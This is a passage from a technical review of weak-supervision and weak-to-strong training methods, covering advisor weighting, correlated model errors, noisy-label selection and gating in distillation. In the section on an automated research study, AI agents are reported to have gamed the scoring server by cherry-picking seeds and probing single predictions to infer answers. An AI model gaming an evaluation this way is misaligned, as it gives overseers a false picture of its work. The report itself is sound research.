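A few correct labels can help with that choice. In *Self-Training with Weak Supervision*, Karamanolakis, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) built ASTRA, which combines such labels with agreement. Its advisors are hand-written rules and the learner's own prediction. Including that prediction matters because, on average, no rule applied to 40% of the items. For each item, a small network compares the learner's features with a learned description of each rule and gives each rule a weight between 0 and 1. Any weight the advisors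 don't get goes to a uniform label, which spreads probability equally over the classes.

Suppose one rule labels an email as spam and has a weight of 0.8. The learner has a weight of 0.6 and predicts spam with probability 0.3. The weights must total 2, so the remaining 0.6 goes to the uniform label, which gives spam a probability of 0.5. The combined probability of spam is (0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5)/2 = 0.64.

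ASTRA trains the weights with two losses. One is the cross-entropy between the combined label and the correct label on the small trusted set. The other is the entropy of the combined label on all other items, which falls when the weight goes to advisors that agree. If two rules agree and a third disagrees, this loss is lowest when the two get full weight and the third gets none. If only two rules apply and they disagree, the loss is equally low whichever one gets the weight, so minimizing it can't determine which to trust.

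Karamanolakis and colleagues tested ASTRA on six text and census tasks with 68 to 1,842 correct labels each. The table gives accuracy on TREC, F1 on Spouse, and a plain average of the main score over all six tasks:

| Method | Question types (TREC) | Married couples (Spouse) | Six-task average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the rules | 60.9 | 44.2 | 59.5 |
| Correct labels only | 66.5 | 47.9 | 74.9 |
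| Snorkel, then correct labels | 65.3 | 49.2 | 76.2 |
| Learner labels its own data, no rules | 71.1 | 51.4 | 76.8 |
| ASTRA | 80.3 | 62.3 | 82.2 |

Agreement accounts for a small part of the gain. In tests that left out one component at a time, removing the entropy loss lowered average performance from 88.1% to 86.9%, while removing the learner's predictions as an advisor lowered it to 85.3%.

The individual weights are also less reliable than the final labels. For a question about the name of President Lyndon Johnson's reform program, two of four rules wrongly voted that the answer was a person. ASTRA gave one of them a weight of 0 and the other a weight of 1. The combined label was still correct because another rule and the learner, both with full weight, voted for "entity".

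### Learning the weights together with the learner

ASTRA uses some correct labels to choose between advisors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tried to do without correct labels. They studied advisors that label unfamiliar data, as when a radiologist reads scans from a new machine. In their first test, a small image model learned from ordinary photographs, then labelled corrupted ones for a larger model. For 11 of 19 kinds of corruption, the larger model was less accurate than its advisor.

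Their method, RAVEN, trains the learner $f$ on a weighted mix of the labels of $M$ advisors $g_i$, and adjusts the weights at the same time:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\Big(f(x),\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}\theta_i\, g_i(x)\Big), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M}\theta_i = 1$$

CE is the cross-entropy and, as with a mixing gate, $L$ is the weighted average of the learner's losses on the individual advisors' labels. For a fixed learner, $L$ falls fastest when weight moves to the advisor whose labels the learner already predicts best. Early in training the learner's predictions are poor, so this advisor's labels may match them only by chance. The learner would then copy this advisor and match it more closely.

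To prevent this shortcut, RAVEN starts with easy samples, the items on which all the advisors agree. It keeps the weights equal during this phase, which takes 10% to 50% of training, and then adjusts them using all the data.

The table gives accuracy in percent with three advisors, which differed only in the random seed used for training:

| Data | Average advisor | Learner, one advisor | Learner, equal weights | Learner, RAVEN | Learner, correct labels |
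|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photos, new cameras | 43.83 | 46.82 | 49.38 | 52.79 | 94.76 |
| Tissue images, new hospital | 66.90 | 67.83 | 72.18 | 73.67 | 97.93 |
| Satellite images, later years | 26.18 | 25.68 | 27.54 | 29.46 | 59.72 |
| ImageNet photos, no shift | 54.90 | 66.83 | 67.11 | 67.90 | 74.49 |

Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN improved on equal weights by 55% on the three shifted datasets, measured by the performance gap recovered. That share rose from about 10% to 16%, so most of the gap remained. Averaging the advisors raised accuracy by about 3 points, and RAVEN added 2.2 more. Results were much better on shifted product reviews. When a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model advised a 7-billion-parameter one, accuracy was 67.64% with equal weights, 70.15% with RAVEN and 70.78% with correct labels.

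RAVEN usually gave the highest weight to the most accurate advisor. Jeon and colleagues' explanation for this assumes that the advisors' combined prediction resembles the best advisor's, which is again a form of trust in the majority. RAVEN also learns a single weight for each advisor and uses it for every input, whereas some distillation methods use a separate weight for each word. Jeon and colleagues tried weights that vary by input, but they worked less well.

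### How much models' errors overlap

All these methods work best when advisors make different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

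In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model did better than the vote, at 90.5%, but finding that model requires correct labels.

Some shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a question that all four tested models answered with D, although the answer key lists B. The paper compares confident errors across companies on just 46 questions, but it also warns against treating agreement between model families as evidence of correctness.

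Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept fractions $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a fraction

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two advisors are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong together 1% of the time if their errors are independent, and 4.2% if the correlation is 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving both error rates reduces it to 2.0%. In tests with probes on 15 models, choosing two models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and with another type of probe they rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

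Some shared errors are detectable without labels. A model that accepts both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72" must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both claims, they share an error. But if both models accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and look just like agreement on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues prove that counting the cases where both models contradict themselves gives the highest lower bound on shared errors that can be guaranteed without labels.

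### Advisors that resemble the learner

Overlap between an advisor and the learner matters too, because an advisor that makes the same mistakes as the learner has little to teach it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

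Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, computed from the models' probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies. On questions with two options, two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree 82% of the time. If they agree 90% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

Goel and colleagues then trained larger models on smaller ones' labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The more similar the advisor and the learner were before training, the less the learner gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation came from the accuracy gap between the two models. After controlling for that gap, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity explained about 12% of the remaining variation. They caution that they have not shown that similarity causes the smaller gains.

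Learners picked up some knowledge from the advisor that training on correct labels did not give them. On questions that the advisor got right but a copy of the learner trained on correct labels got wrong, the learner trained on the advisor's labels was right 42% of the time. Such gains may become harder to find, because among 130 models, the more capable ones had mistakes that were more alike.

### Which errors the learner absorbs

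Li and Cai's theory, published in November 2026, describes what a learner takes from a mix of advisors. It considers a projection learner, which fits the labels with the closest function it can represent, as least squares does on a fixed set of features. Advisor $j$ outputs the truth plus an error, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. The learner's average squared error is then

$$R(w) = A + w^{\top}\Gamma w = A + \sum_{j,k} w_j w_k \Gamma_{jk}$$

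$A$ is the error that would remain even with correct labels, because the learner can't represent the whole truth. $\Gamma_{jk}$ is the average product of the errors of advisors $j$ and $k$, counting only the parts that the learner can represent. $\Gamma_{jj}$ measures how much of advisor $j$'s error the learner absorbs. For two different advisors, a negative $\Gamma_{jk}$ means their absorbed errors partly cancel.

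An inaccurate advisor can therefore still deserve a high weight if the learner can't represent most of the advisor's error. Choosing weights to minimise the error of the advisors' combined labels would give such an advisor almost no weight. Li and Cai prove that the learner's error above $A$ can then be arbitrarily many times larger than with the best weights.

Unlabelled data can't always show which weights are best. Li and Cai construct an example from three independent inputs, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each either 1 or −1 with equal probability. The learner can represent $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. The advisors are $g_1 = 2u+z+v$ and $g_2 = -2u+z-v$, and the truth is either $\tfrac12u+v$ or its exact opposite. The inputs and the advisors' outputs are the same in both worlds, so a learner trained on either advisor is also the same. Its error is not:

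| Weights on the two advisors | Error if the truth is $\tfrac12u+v$ | Error if the truth is $-\tfrac12u-v$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5/8 and 3/8 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 3/8 and 5/8 | 3 | 2 |

The best weights are (5/8, 3/8) in one world and (3/8, 5/8) in the other. Without correct labels, no method can guarantee an expected error less than 0.25 above the best in both worlds, and equal weights give a gap of exactly 0.25. It is also unclear whether to train a learner at all, because one trained only on advisor 1's labels has an error 1 higher than the advisor's own in the first world and 3 lower in the second.

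If these were the only two possible truths, one correct label would identify the right one. If the truth could be anything, the missing information is a single number, the average product of the truth and $u$. A trusted set gives an estimate of it. With 4 noiseless correct labels, weights based on this estimate have an expected error 0.25 above the best, the same as equal weights. With 16 labels, this excess falls to about 0.06. In general, choosing weights for $m$ advisors requires at most $m-1$ such numbers, however many features the learner has.

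Assumptions like Dawid and Skene's can further reduce the need for correct labels. Suppose there are at least three advisors, and each one's error is unrelated to what the learner would learn from any of the others. Unlabelled data then determine everything needed to choose the weights except one common scale factor, which the learner can estimate from a few correct labels. But unlabelled data can't show whether the learner will beat its advisors or whether the assumption holds.

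The theory covers squared loss and a single linear learner that all the advisors share, such as a linear layer on top of a frozen network. The learner's settings, including step size and stopping time, must not depend on the labels. Fine-tuning a whole network generally breaks these conditions, as does choosing new settings for each mix of advisors. Li and Cai's experiments use only synthetic data. In one of them, the rank correlation between an advisor's accuracy and its value to the learner was 0.70 when errors had no particular direction and 0.34 when they were structured. They leave open how often real advisors show such a mismatch between accuracy and value.

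## When should a stronger learner overrule a weaker advisor?

Comparing advisors only with one another ignores the learner's own predictions, which may become more accurate than any advisor's. Small-loss selection is an older method that uses these predictions. At each step, the learner trains only on the labels to which it already assigns the highest probability, which are the ones with the smallest loss. This requires no labels known to be correct, but it only works if the learner's early predictions are more accurate than the labels it is selecting from.

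### Why networks fit correct labels first

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a small network 100 times, each time for one pass through the data from different random parameters. With real data, the network classified many examples correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run. With random noise as the inputs, examples differed much less in how often they were classified correctly. They concluded that networks learn shared patterns before they memorise exceptions.

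Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, use gradients to explain why a network learns the right labels before it memorises the wrong ones. Each example pulls on the learner's parameters in proportion to the gap between its label and the learner's prediction. Suppose 60 of 100 labels are right and the learner first gives every answer a probability of 0.5. Each label then pulls with a strength of 0.5, for a total of 30 from the right labels and 20 from the wrong ones. Once the learner gives the correct answers a probability of 0.9, each right label pulls with a strength of only 0.1 and each wrong one with 0.9. The right labels now total 6 and the wrong ones 36, and a network with enough parameters starts to memorise the wrong labels one by one.

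They proved that this happens even in a linear model with two classes, when the errors are random and most labels are correct. Among the thousand items, 140 of the 200 labels on kind B are wrong, so the same arithmetic pushes the model toward the wrong answer on that kind from the first step.

Their own method preserves the early predictions instead of selecting examples. It adds a term to the loss:

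$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big(1-\langle p_i, t_i\rangle\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the learner's current prediction, $t_i$ is a target built from its past predictions, and $\langle p_i, t_i\rangle$ is larger when the two match. Suppose there are two classes, $p_i$ and $t_i$ both give the correct class a probability of 0.9, and $\lambda$ is 2. The term then reduces the pull of a wrong label from 0.9 to 0.1 and increases the pull of a right label from 0.1 to 0.9. If the early prediction was wrong, the same term makes the mistake harder to correct.

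Networks also start memorising real labelling errors sooner than artificial ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared human mistakes on CIFAR images with artificial ones at the same error rate, and found that networks memorised the human mistakes more easily. The paper attributes this to people's tendency to mislabel misleading or ambiguous images.

### How selection mistakes build up

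If a learner keeps a wrong label, training on it lowers that label's loss, which makes the learner more likely to keep it next time. The learner doesn't train on a correct label that it narrowly rejects, and may reject it again.

*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) weakens this loop by training two networks of the same design from different random parameters. In each batch, each network picks the examples with the smallest losses, and the other network trains on them. The share they keep falls over the first ten passes through the data until it equals the share of correct labels, which the user has to know or estimate. With 45% of labels wrong and batches of 128, each network eventually keeps about 70 examples per batch.

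The table compares test accuracy with ordinary training and with MentorNet, a method in which one network selects its own examples. "Shifted" labels all move from one class to the same other class:

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | One network | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20%, random | 76.25 | 80.76 | 82.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50%, random | 48.87 | 71.10 | 74.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45%, shifted | 49.50 | 58.14 | 72.62 |
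| CIFAR-100 | 45%, shifted | 31.99 | 31.60 | 34.81 |

On CIFAR-10, co-teaching helped most when the label errors followed a pattern. *Robust Collaborative Learning with Noisy Labels* measured the share of selected examples that were labeled correctly. With shifted labels, this share was 68% for a single network and 79% for co-teaching, but with random errors it was 84% for both.

Accuracy also depends heavily on how many examples the networks drop. On handwritten digits with 45% of labels shifted, accuracy was 66.7% when the networks dropped 23% of the examples, 87.6% when they dropped 45%, 97.9% at 56%, and 69.5% at 68%.

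Two networks can correct each other only where their mistakes differ. On inputs where the advisor's usual answer is wrong, both would learn that answer and pass each other the same wrong labels.

### What a pretrained learner can add

The networks in these experiments began with random parameters, so they learned everything about the task from the labels. A large language model has already learned a great deal from text and may need the advice only to identify the task.

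When there are two possible labels and the learner and advisor disagree, exactly one of them is right. The learner should overrule the advisor wherever it wins more than half of these disagreements. Suppose a pretrained learner is right on 80% of both kinds of item, and its mistakes are unrelated to the advisor's:

| Kind | Disagreements | Learner right | Advisor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 184 | 32 | 152 |
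| B | 124 | 112 | 12 |

Always following the advisor gives 820 correct labels, always following the learner gives 800, and overruling the advisor only on B gives 920. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough to decide when to overrule the advisor, because a learner that is slightly less accurate on average can still be more accurate on one kind of input.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse where a learner's advantage can come from. They begin with ridge regression, which fits a linear rule while penalising large coefficients. If both models use it and the learner has no other knowledge, the learner can do better than the advisor only when the advisor's penalty was below the best value. The learner's own penalty then removes some of the noise that the advisor fitted.

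Pretraining can also help a learner outperform its advisor. In one neural-network model, the task has an easy part specific to it and a hard part shared with many other tasks. The learner picks up the easy part from the advisor and keeps what it learned about the hard part in pretraining, even if the advisor could never have learned that part.

### The confidence loss

Work on weak-to-strong training usually reports the performance gap recovered:

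$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{learner's accuracy} - \text{advisor's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{advisor's accuracy}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the learner only matches its advisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. A negative PGR means it does worse than the advisor.

The confidence loss in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* is a mixing gate for tasks with yes-or-no answers. If $a(x)$ is the probability of "yes" in the weak label and $\hat f(x)$ is the learner's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1, the target is

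$$(1-\alpha)\,a(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x)$$

Suppose the learner answers yes, but the weak label gives yes a probability of 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the target probability of yes is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, which favors the learner's answer. With $\alpha = 0.25$, it is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.4, which favors the advisor's answer.

When $\alpha$, the weight on the learner's own answer, is 0.25, the learner's yes wins only if the advisor gives yes a probability above one third. Above 0.5, the learner's answer always wins. At exactly 0.5, it wins unless the advisor is completely certain of the opposite answer, which produces a tie. Burns and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.75 for their largest learners and 0.5 for the others. They raised it from 0 over the first fifth of training, so the advice dominated at the start.

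Despite its name, the loss takes little account of how confident the learner is. The method sets the cutoff for "yes" so that half of each batch falls above it. A prediction of 0.51, or even 0.45, therefore counts as a full yes if it is in the top half. This cutoff stops the learner from drifting towards one answer for everything, but it assumes that yes and no are equally common. The formula also doesn't check whether the learner is more likely than the advisor to be right.

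The original experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks. With the weakest advisor and the strongest learner, the loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Learners copied fewer of their advisors' mistakes, and in a few settings they matched the correct answers more closely than the labels they had trained on. The loss did slightly worse than plain training for smaller learners.

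Those learners were poor at imitating their advisors' mistakes, which may have made the method look more effective than it is. Burns and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence giving the advisor's opinion to every prompt, which made the opinion trivial to copy. With plain training, the average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

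Later tests found smaller gains. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports only a slight improvement with GPT-2 models and $\alpha = 0.2$. The research group EleutherAI tried several modifications of plain training, and only a variant of the confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent gains.

### Predicting whether the learner knows the answer

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) use a gate to predict whether the learner is right before letting it overrule the advisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead train their gate to predict whether the advisor is right.

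Lang and colleagues have the learner answer questions from another dataset that has correct labels, then train it to predict, from the question alone, whether its answer is right. On the new task, the learner's answer replaces the weak label if its predicted probability of being right is above 0.8. Otherwise the weak label stays, with a small adjustment towards the labels of similar questions in the batch.

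With GPT-2 as the advisor and the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen-14B as the learner, accuracy on three question-answering tasks was:

| Method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 64.70 | 64.91 | 67.17 |
| Plain training | 77.90 | 65.89 | 71.99 |
| Confidence loss | 82.20 | 62.22 | 73.37 |
| Selective overruling | 83.30 | 68.64 | 75.11 |
| Correct labels | 93.40 | 89.91 | 89.72 |

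The confidence loss recovered 61% of the gap on SciQ, but on BoolQ its PGR was −10.8%. When a better advisor with 78.92% accuracy on BoolQ replaced GPT-2, the same loss raised the same learner's accuracy from 80.85% to 82.53%. The learner was the same with both advisors, so its knowledge from pretraining can't explain the difference. A likely reason is that the learner's predictions during training already reflect the advisor's labels, so a poor advisor can also degrade the predictions that are supposed to overrule it.

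Most of the selective method's benefit came from the check. With the better advisor, PGR on CosmosQA was 44.6%, but it fell to 21.1% without the check and to 37.7% without the adjustment towards similar questions. The check also worked when Lang and colleagues trained it on different datasets, with accuracy on SciQ between 89.8% and 90.7%.

The comparison is not quite equal, because the method has correct labels from another dataset and the confidence loss doesn't. In the published examples, each input is a question with a proposed answer, and the learner has to judge whether that answer is right. In the three examples with scores of 99.6%, the proposed answer is right, such as "cancer" for the disease caused by unregulated cell division. In the three with scores near 13%, it is wrong but close, such as "acid snow" for acid rain. Six examples are too few to prove much, but if the pattern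 holds more widely, the check's score partly reflects whether the proposed answer is right, and the learner would overrule the advisor mostly to accept answers the advisor had rejected.

### An automated search for gates

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study in which AI agents searched for better ways to train on weak labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel, each starting from a different broad suggestion, such as reweighting the data. The copies could run experiments, share findings and code with each other, and submit predictions to a server that returned the PGR.

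The advisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the learner was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has eight times as many parameters. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The training data came from the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets, and the test also included two benchmarks from other sources. Two further tasks, checking math solutions and checking code, tested whether the methods would transfer.

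Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, but not the one that scored 0.97. Three of the five judge the advice using the learner's own internal activity or predictions.

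**Agreement with a probe (PGR 0.93).** This method fits a probe to the learner's activations without labels, searching for a pattern that gives confident, opposite answers when the two replies swap places. The pattern divides the pairs into two groups but doesn't determine which answer each group represents, so the method chooses the assignment that agrees with most of the weak labels.

If the probe and the advisor agree on an example's label, the example's weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, its weight is the lower confidence times a small discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.1 and confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, the weight is 0.9 for agreement and 0.07 for disagreement. Disagreement therefore greatly reduces an example's influence on training but doesn't change its weak label.

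The learner can depart from the advice in the next stage. The method makes random changes to the learner's parameters and favours those that make its answers confident and consistent when the replies swap places. But a learner that always prefers the longer reply would also get a perfect score for consistency. Finally, the method combines 16 learners trained from different random seeds. The PGR of 0.93 is for the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much the weights contribute.

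One method models the advisor's errors and reaches a PGR of 0.78. Before any training, it prompts the learner for its preference in several ways, showing the replies in both orders. It then fits a model of how often the advisor is wrong, based on the advisor's confidence, the strength and stability of the learner's preference, and whether the two agree. Finally, it combines the two opinions using Bayes' rule.

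Suppose the learner gives reply A a probability of 0.7 and the advisor picks B. If the advisor is right 80% of the time on such inputs, whichever reply is better, the new probability of A is

$$\frac{0.7\times0.2}{0.7\times0.2+0.3\times0.8}\approx0.37$$

The advisor's answer stands. If the advisor is right only 55% of the time, the result is 0.66 and the learner overrules it. The method trains the learner on these probabilities, uses the learner's predictions to re-estimate the advisor's errors, and repeats this once.

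This is the most explicit of the three rules for overruling, but it relies on advisor error rates estimated without correct labels. The accuracies of three independent advisors can be estimated from how often they agree, but this method has only the learner and the advisor to compare. It therefore assumes that the learner's initial probabilities are roughly correct. Where the learner is confidently wrong, the method is likely to count the disagreement as the advisor's error.

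The third method (PGR 0.75) scores each weak label by how well the learner's features predict it and how many neighbouring examples share it. It also favours examples in dense regions and labels on which the advisor is moderately confident (a probability of around 0.89). The learner then trains on the highest-scoring half. Like other checks against neighbours, this method would favour the advisor's mistakes on kind B.

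### How much the search proves

None of these gates trains directly on correct labels, but correct labels influenced which gates were chosen. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set effectively became a validation set because the agents could submit as often as they liked. The search resembles the outer problem in bilevel optimisation, except that the agents changed the whole method instead of the weights.

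Some agents exploited the scoring. They tried many random seeds and kept the best, or changed one prediction at a time to infer the correct answer from the score. On the code task, they ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers disqualified the entries they caught. Limiting submissions suppressed such behaviour only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours.

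One of the simpler methods makes the comparison with the human baseline harder to interpret. It trains first on the half of the labels the advisor is most confident about, then on all of them with smaller steps, and it reached a PGR of 0.68. The researchers had tuned four methods, including training on confident weak labels, and none scored above 0.23. Either the second stage matters a great deal, or much of the improvement came from longer tuning against the test score.

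A new task is therefore a better test. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to the mathematics and code tasks, adjusting their settings but not their design. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. That method relied on the learner's predictions before training, which were much weaker on code.

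The researchers also tried the model of the advisor's errors on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which replies people find helpful. It improved the result by 0.5 points, within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the learner's initial preferences being too weak to correct many labels. They had asked the model only for a single letter, A or B, and suggest that letting it reason first might work better. Anthropic calls the method in this trial the agents' "most effective" in its summary, but according to the detailed account, it is the one with a PGR of 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 apparently remains untested at that scale.

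Both failures occurred where the learner had little to contribute before training. A small set of correct labels could reveal this in advance by showing which is right when the learner and the advisor disagree.

### Agreement among graders and their neighbours

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves out the learner's opinion. The learner is a grader that scores each step of a language model's reasoning, which is useful because a wrong argument can still reach a right answer. The questions are about biology, such as whether reducing the activity of one gene affects another. Expert labels for every step would cost too much, so the advisors are six automatic labellers.

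Three of the labellers are the same language model with different prompts, and they judge each step directly. The other three are models that continue the solution several times from that step and count the step as correct if more than half of the attempts reach the right final answer. A majority vote decides each step's label. All six labellers use the correct final answer, so this method relies on correct labels for outcomes, though not for steps.

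The method, dual-consensus training, then measures agreement in two ways. The first is 1 minus the variance of the six labels. A five-to-one split scores 0.86, and an even split gets the minimum of 0.75. The second is the average of this score over the 20 most similar steps in other solutions. A cutoff on each score sorts the steps into four groups:

| | Similar steps: labellers agree | Similar steps: labellers disagree |
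|---|---|---|
| This step: labellers agree | P1 | P2 |
| This step: labellers disagree | P3 | P4 |

Chan and colleagues use the groups in two ways to control what the learner trains on. They can choose whole solutions so that the four groups are about equally common, or keep every solution but compute the loss only on steps from certain groups.

In the test, each grader chose the best of eight solutions to each question about a type of cell absent from its training data. A grader trained on 100,000 selected solutions had an F1 score of about 64.5%, compared with 64.0% for one trained on all 351,000. A grader trained only on the labels in P1, about 62% of the total, scored about 64%. Training on P3 alone gave poor results, but adding P3 to P1 improved them, so a label can be useful even when the labellers are split, provided they agree on similar steps.

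Training on selected solutions didn't always help. When another model wrote the solutions, the grader trained on all of them scored 70.6%, while the graders trained on selected solutions scored 68.4% and 69.7%. On questions about genetic variants, selection raised the F1 score from 87.4% to about 89%. A single solution chosen without any grader also scored 87.4% there, so the grader trained on all the data hadn't improved F1.

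If all the labellers make the same mistake on one kind of step, their wrong labels would still fall into P1, the most trusted group. The labellers, the original solution writer and the model that Chan and colleagues turned into the grader are all Qwen3 models, so a mistake common to that family could pass through every stage.

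## How is a teacher model's advice gated when language models are trained on their own outputs?

In on-policy distillation, the learner trains on its own attempts at problems, and the advisor, usually a stronger language model, scores every token. This gives the learner practice at continuing from its own mistakes, which it would not get by training only on the advisor's solutions. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the method matched reinforcement learning on mathematics with a tenth of the compute.

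### What the signal measures

Let $y_t$ be a token that the learner wrote and $c_t$ the prompt plus the text before that token. The signal is

$$\Delta_t = \log \pi_T(y_t\mid c_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the advisor's probability and $\pi_\theta$ the learner's. Training makes the token more likely if $\Delta_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. A token with probability 0.2 under the learner and 0.6 under the advisor has a signal of 1.1. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02, the signal is −3.0.

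This formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the signal measures only how far the learner is from the advisor. Suppose a solution correctly ends in "15" and the learner gave "15" a probability of 0.6. If the advisor wrongly predicts "12" and gives "15" a probability of only 0.05, the signal is about −2.5, and training pushes the learner away from the right answer.

Averaged over the learner's own tokens, the signal is the negative of the reverse KL divergence. KL divergence measures the gap between two sets of probabilities. The reverse form gives most weight to the tokens the learner tends to write, while the forward form gives most weight to those the advisor favours. If the advisor gives two good tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the learner gives them 0.98 and 0.02, the reverse KL is 0.60 and the forward KL is 1.27. Reverse KL therefore does less to stop a learner from settling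 on one option. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) found that the use of reverse KL, rather than training on the learner's own text, is the main reason on-policy distillation narrows a model's output.

Two studies found that the signal predicts correctness poorly. *DiffGate* (Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh, 2026) averaged the disagreement over each attempt by a 1.7-billion-parameter learner. The average separated right attempts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.50 and 0.49 on mathematics and 0.60 on code. *When and Where to Trust the Teacher* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The advisor's scores favoured the wrong attempt in 39.1% to 50.8% of pairs, depending on the point in training. Both studies used learners that had already trained by distillation, so the learners may already have learned the most useful corrections.

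### Gates on single tokens

Researchers have responded in opposite ways to high entropy in the advisor's probabilities. Zhang, Yang and colleagues reduce the advisor's influence at high-entropy tokens with the weight $\exp(-H_t/\tau)$, where $H_t$ is the entropy at the token and $\tau$ is a constant. With $\tau = 1$, an entropy of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.82 and an entropy of 1.5 gives 0.22. These weights control how the verifier's reward is divided among the tokens in an attempt. Tokens that the advisor rates highly get more of the credit in a correct attempt and less of the blame in a wrong one.

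The small learner's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 20.28% without this sharing, 21.11% with sharing but no entropy weights, and 25.62% with both. Most of the gain from adding entropy weights came from one benchmark of 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 42.46% to 52.04%.

Jin and colleagues instead increase the advisor's influence at uncertain tokens. They keep the usual signal everywhere and add forward KL where the entropy exceeds 0.8, so that the learner keeps several options open. They reason that high entropy often marks a point with several valid ways to continue, which fits the branch-viability test, where 97% of the uncertain points were harmless. Across three sizes of learner, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points, and the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 1.4 to 5.1 points. Since both treatments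 of entropy improved results, entropy alone isn't enough to determine how much to trust the advice.

A gate can also use the signal $\Delta_t$ itself. In *Self-Distilled Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) train agents that act over many steps, for example in a text game about household tasks. Their advisor is the learner with retrieved tips added to its prompt, and the weight on its advice is $\sigma(5\Delta_t)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. A signal of +0.5 gets a weight of 0.92, and −0.5 gets 0.08. They trust the advisor's approval more than its rejection because a low score may only mean that the tips were irrelevant or the model used them badly.

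In the household game, a 1.7-billion-parameter learner succeeded 46.1% of the time with reinforcement learning alone, 32.0% with ungated advice, and 53.9% with gated advice. For a 3-billion-parameter learner, the figures were 75.0%, 81.2% and 84.4%. On questions that required searching for information, gated advice was slightly worse than ungated advice for these two learners and 2 points better for a larger one. Gating seems most useful where ungated advice hurts performance, but it can't detect mistakes that the learner and the advisor share.

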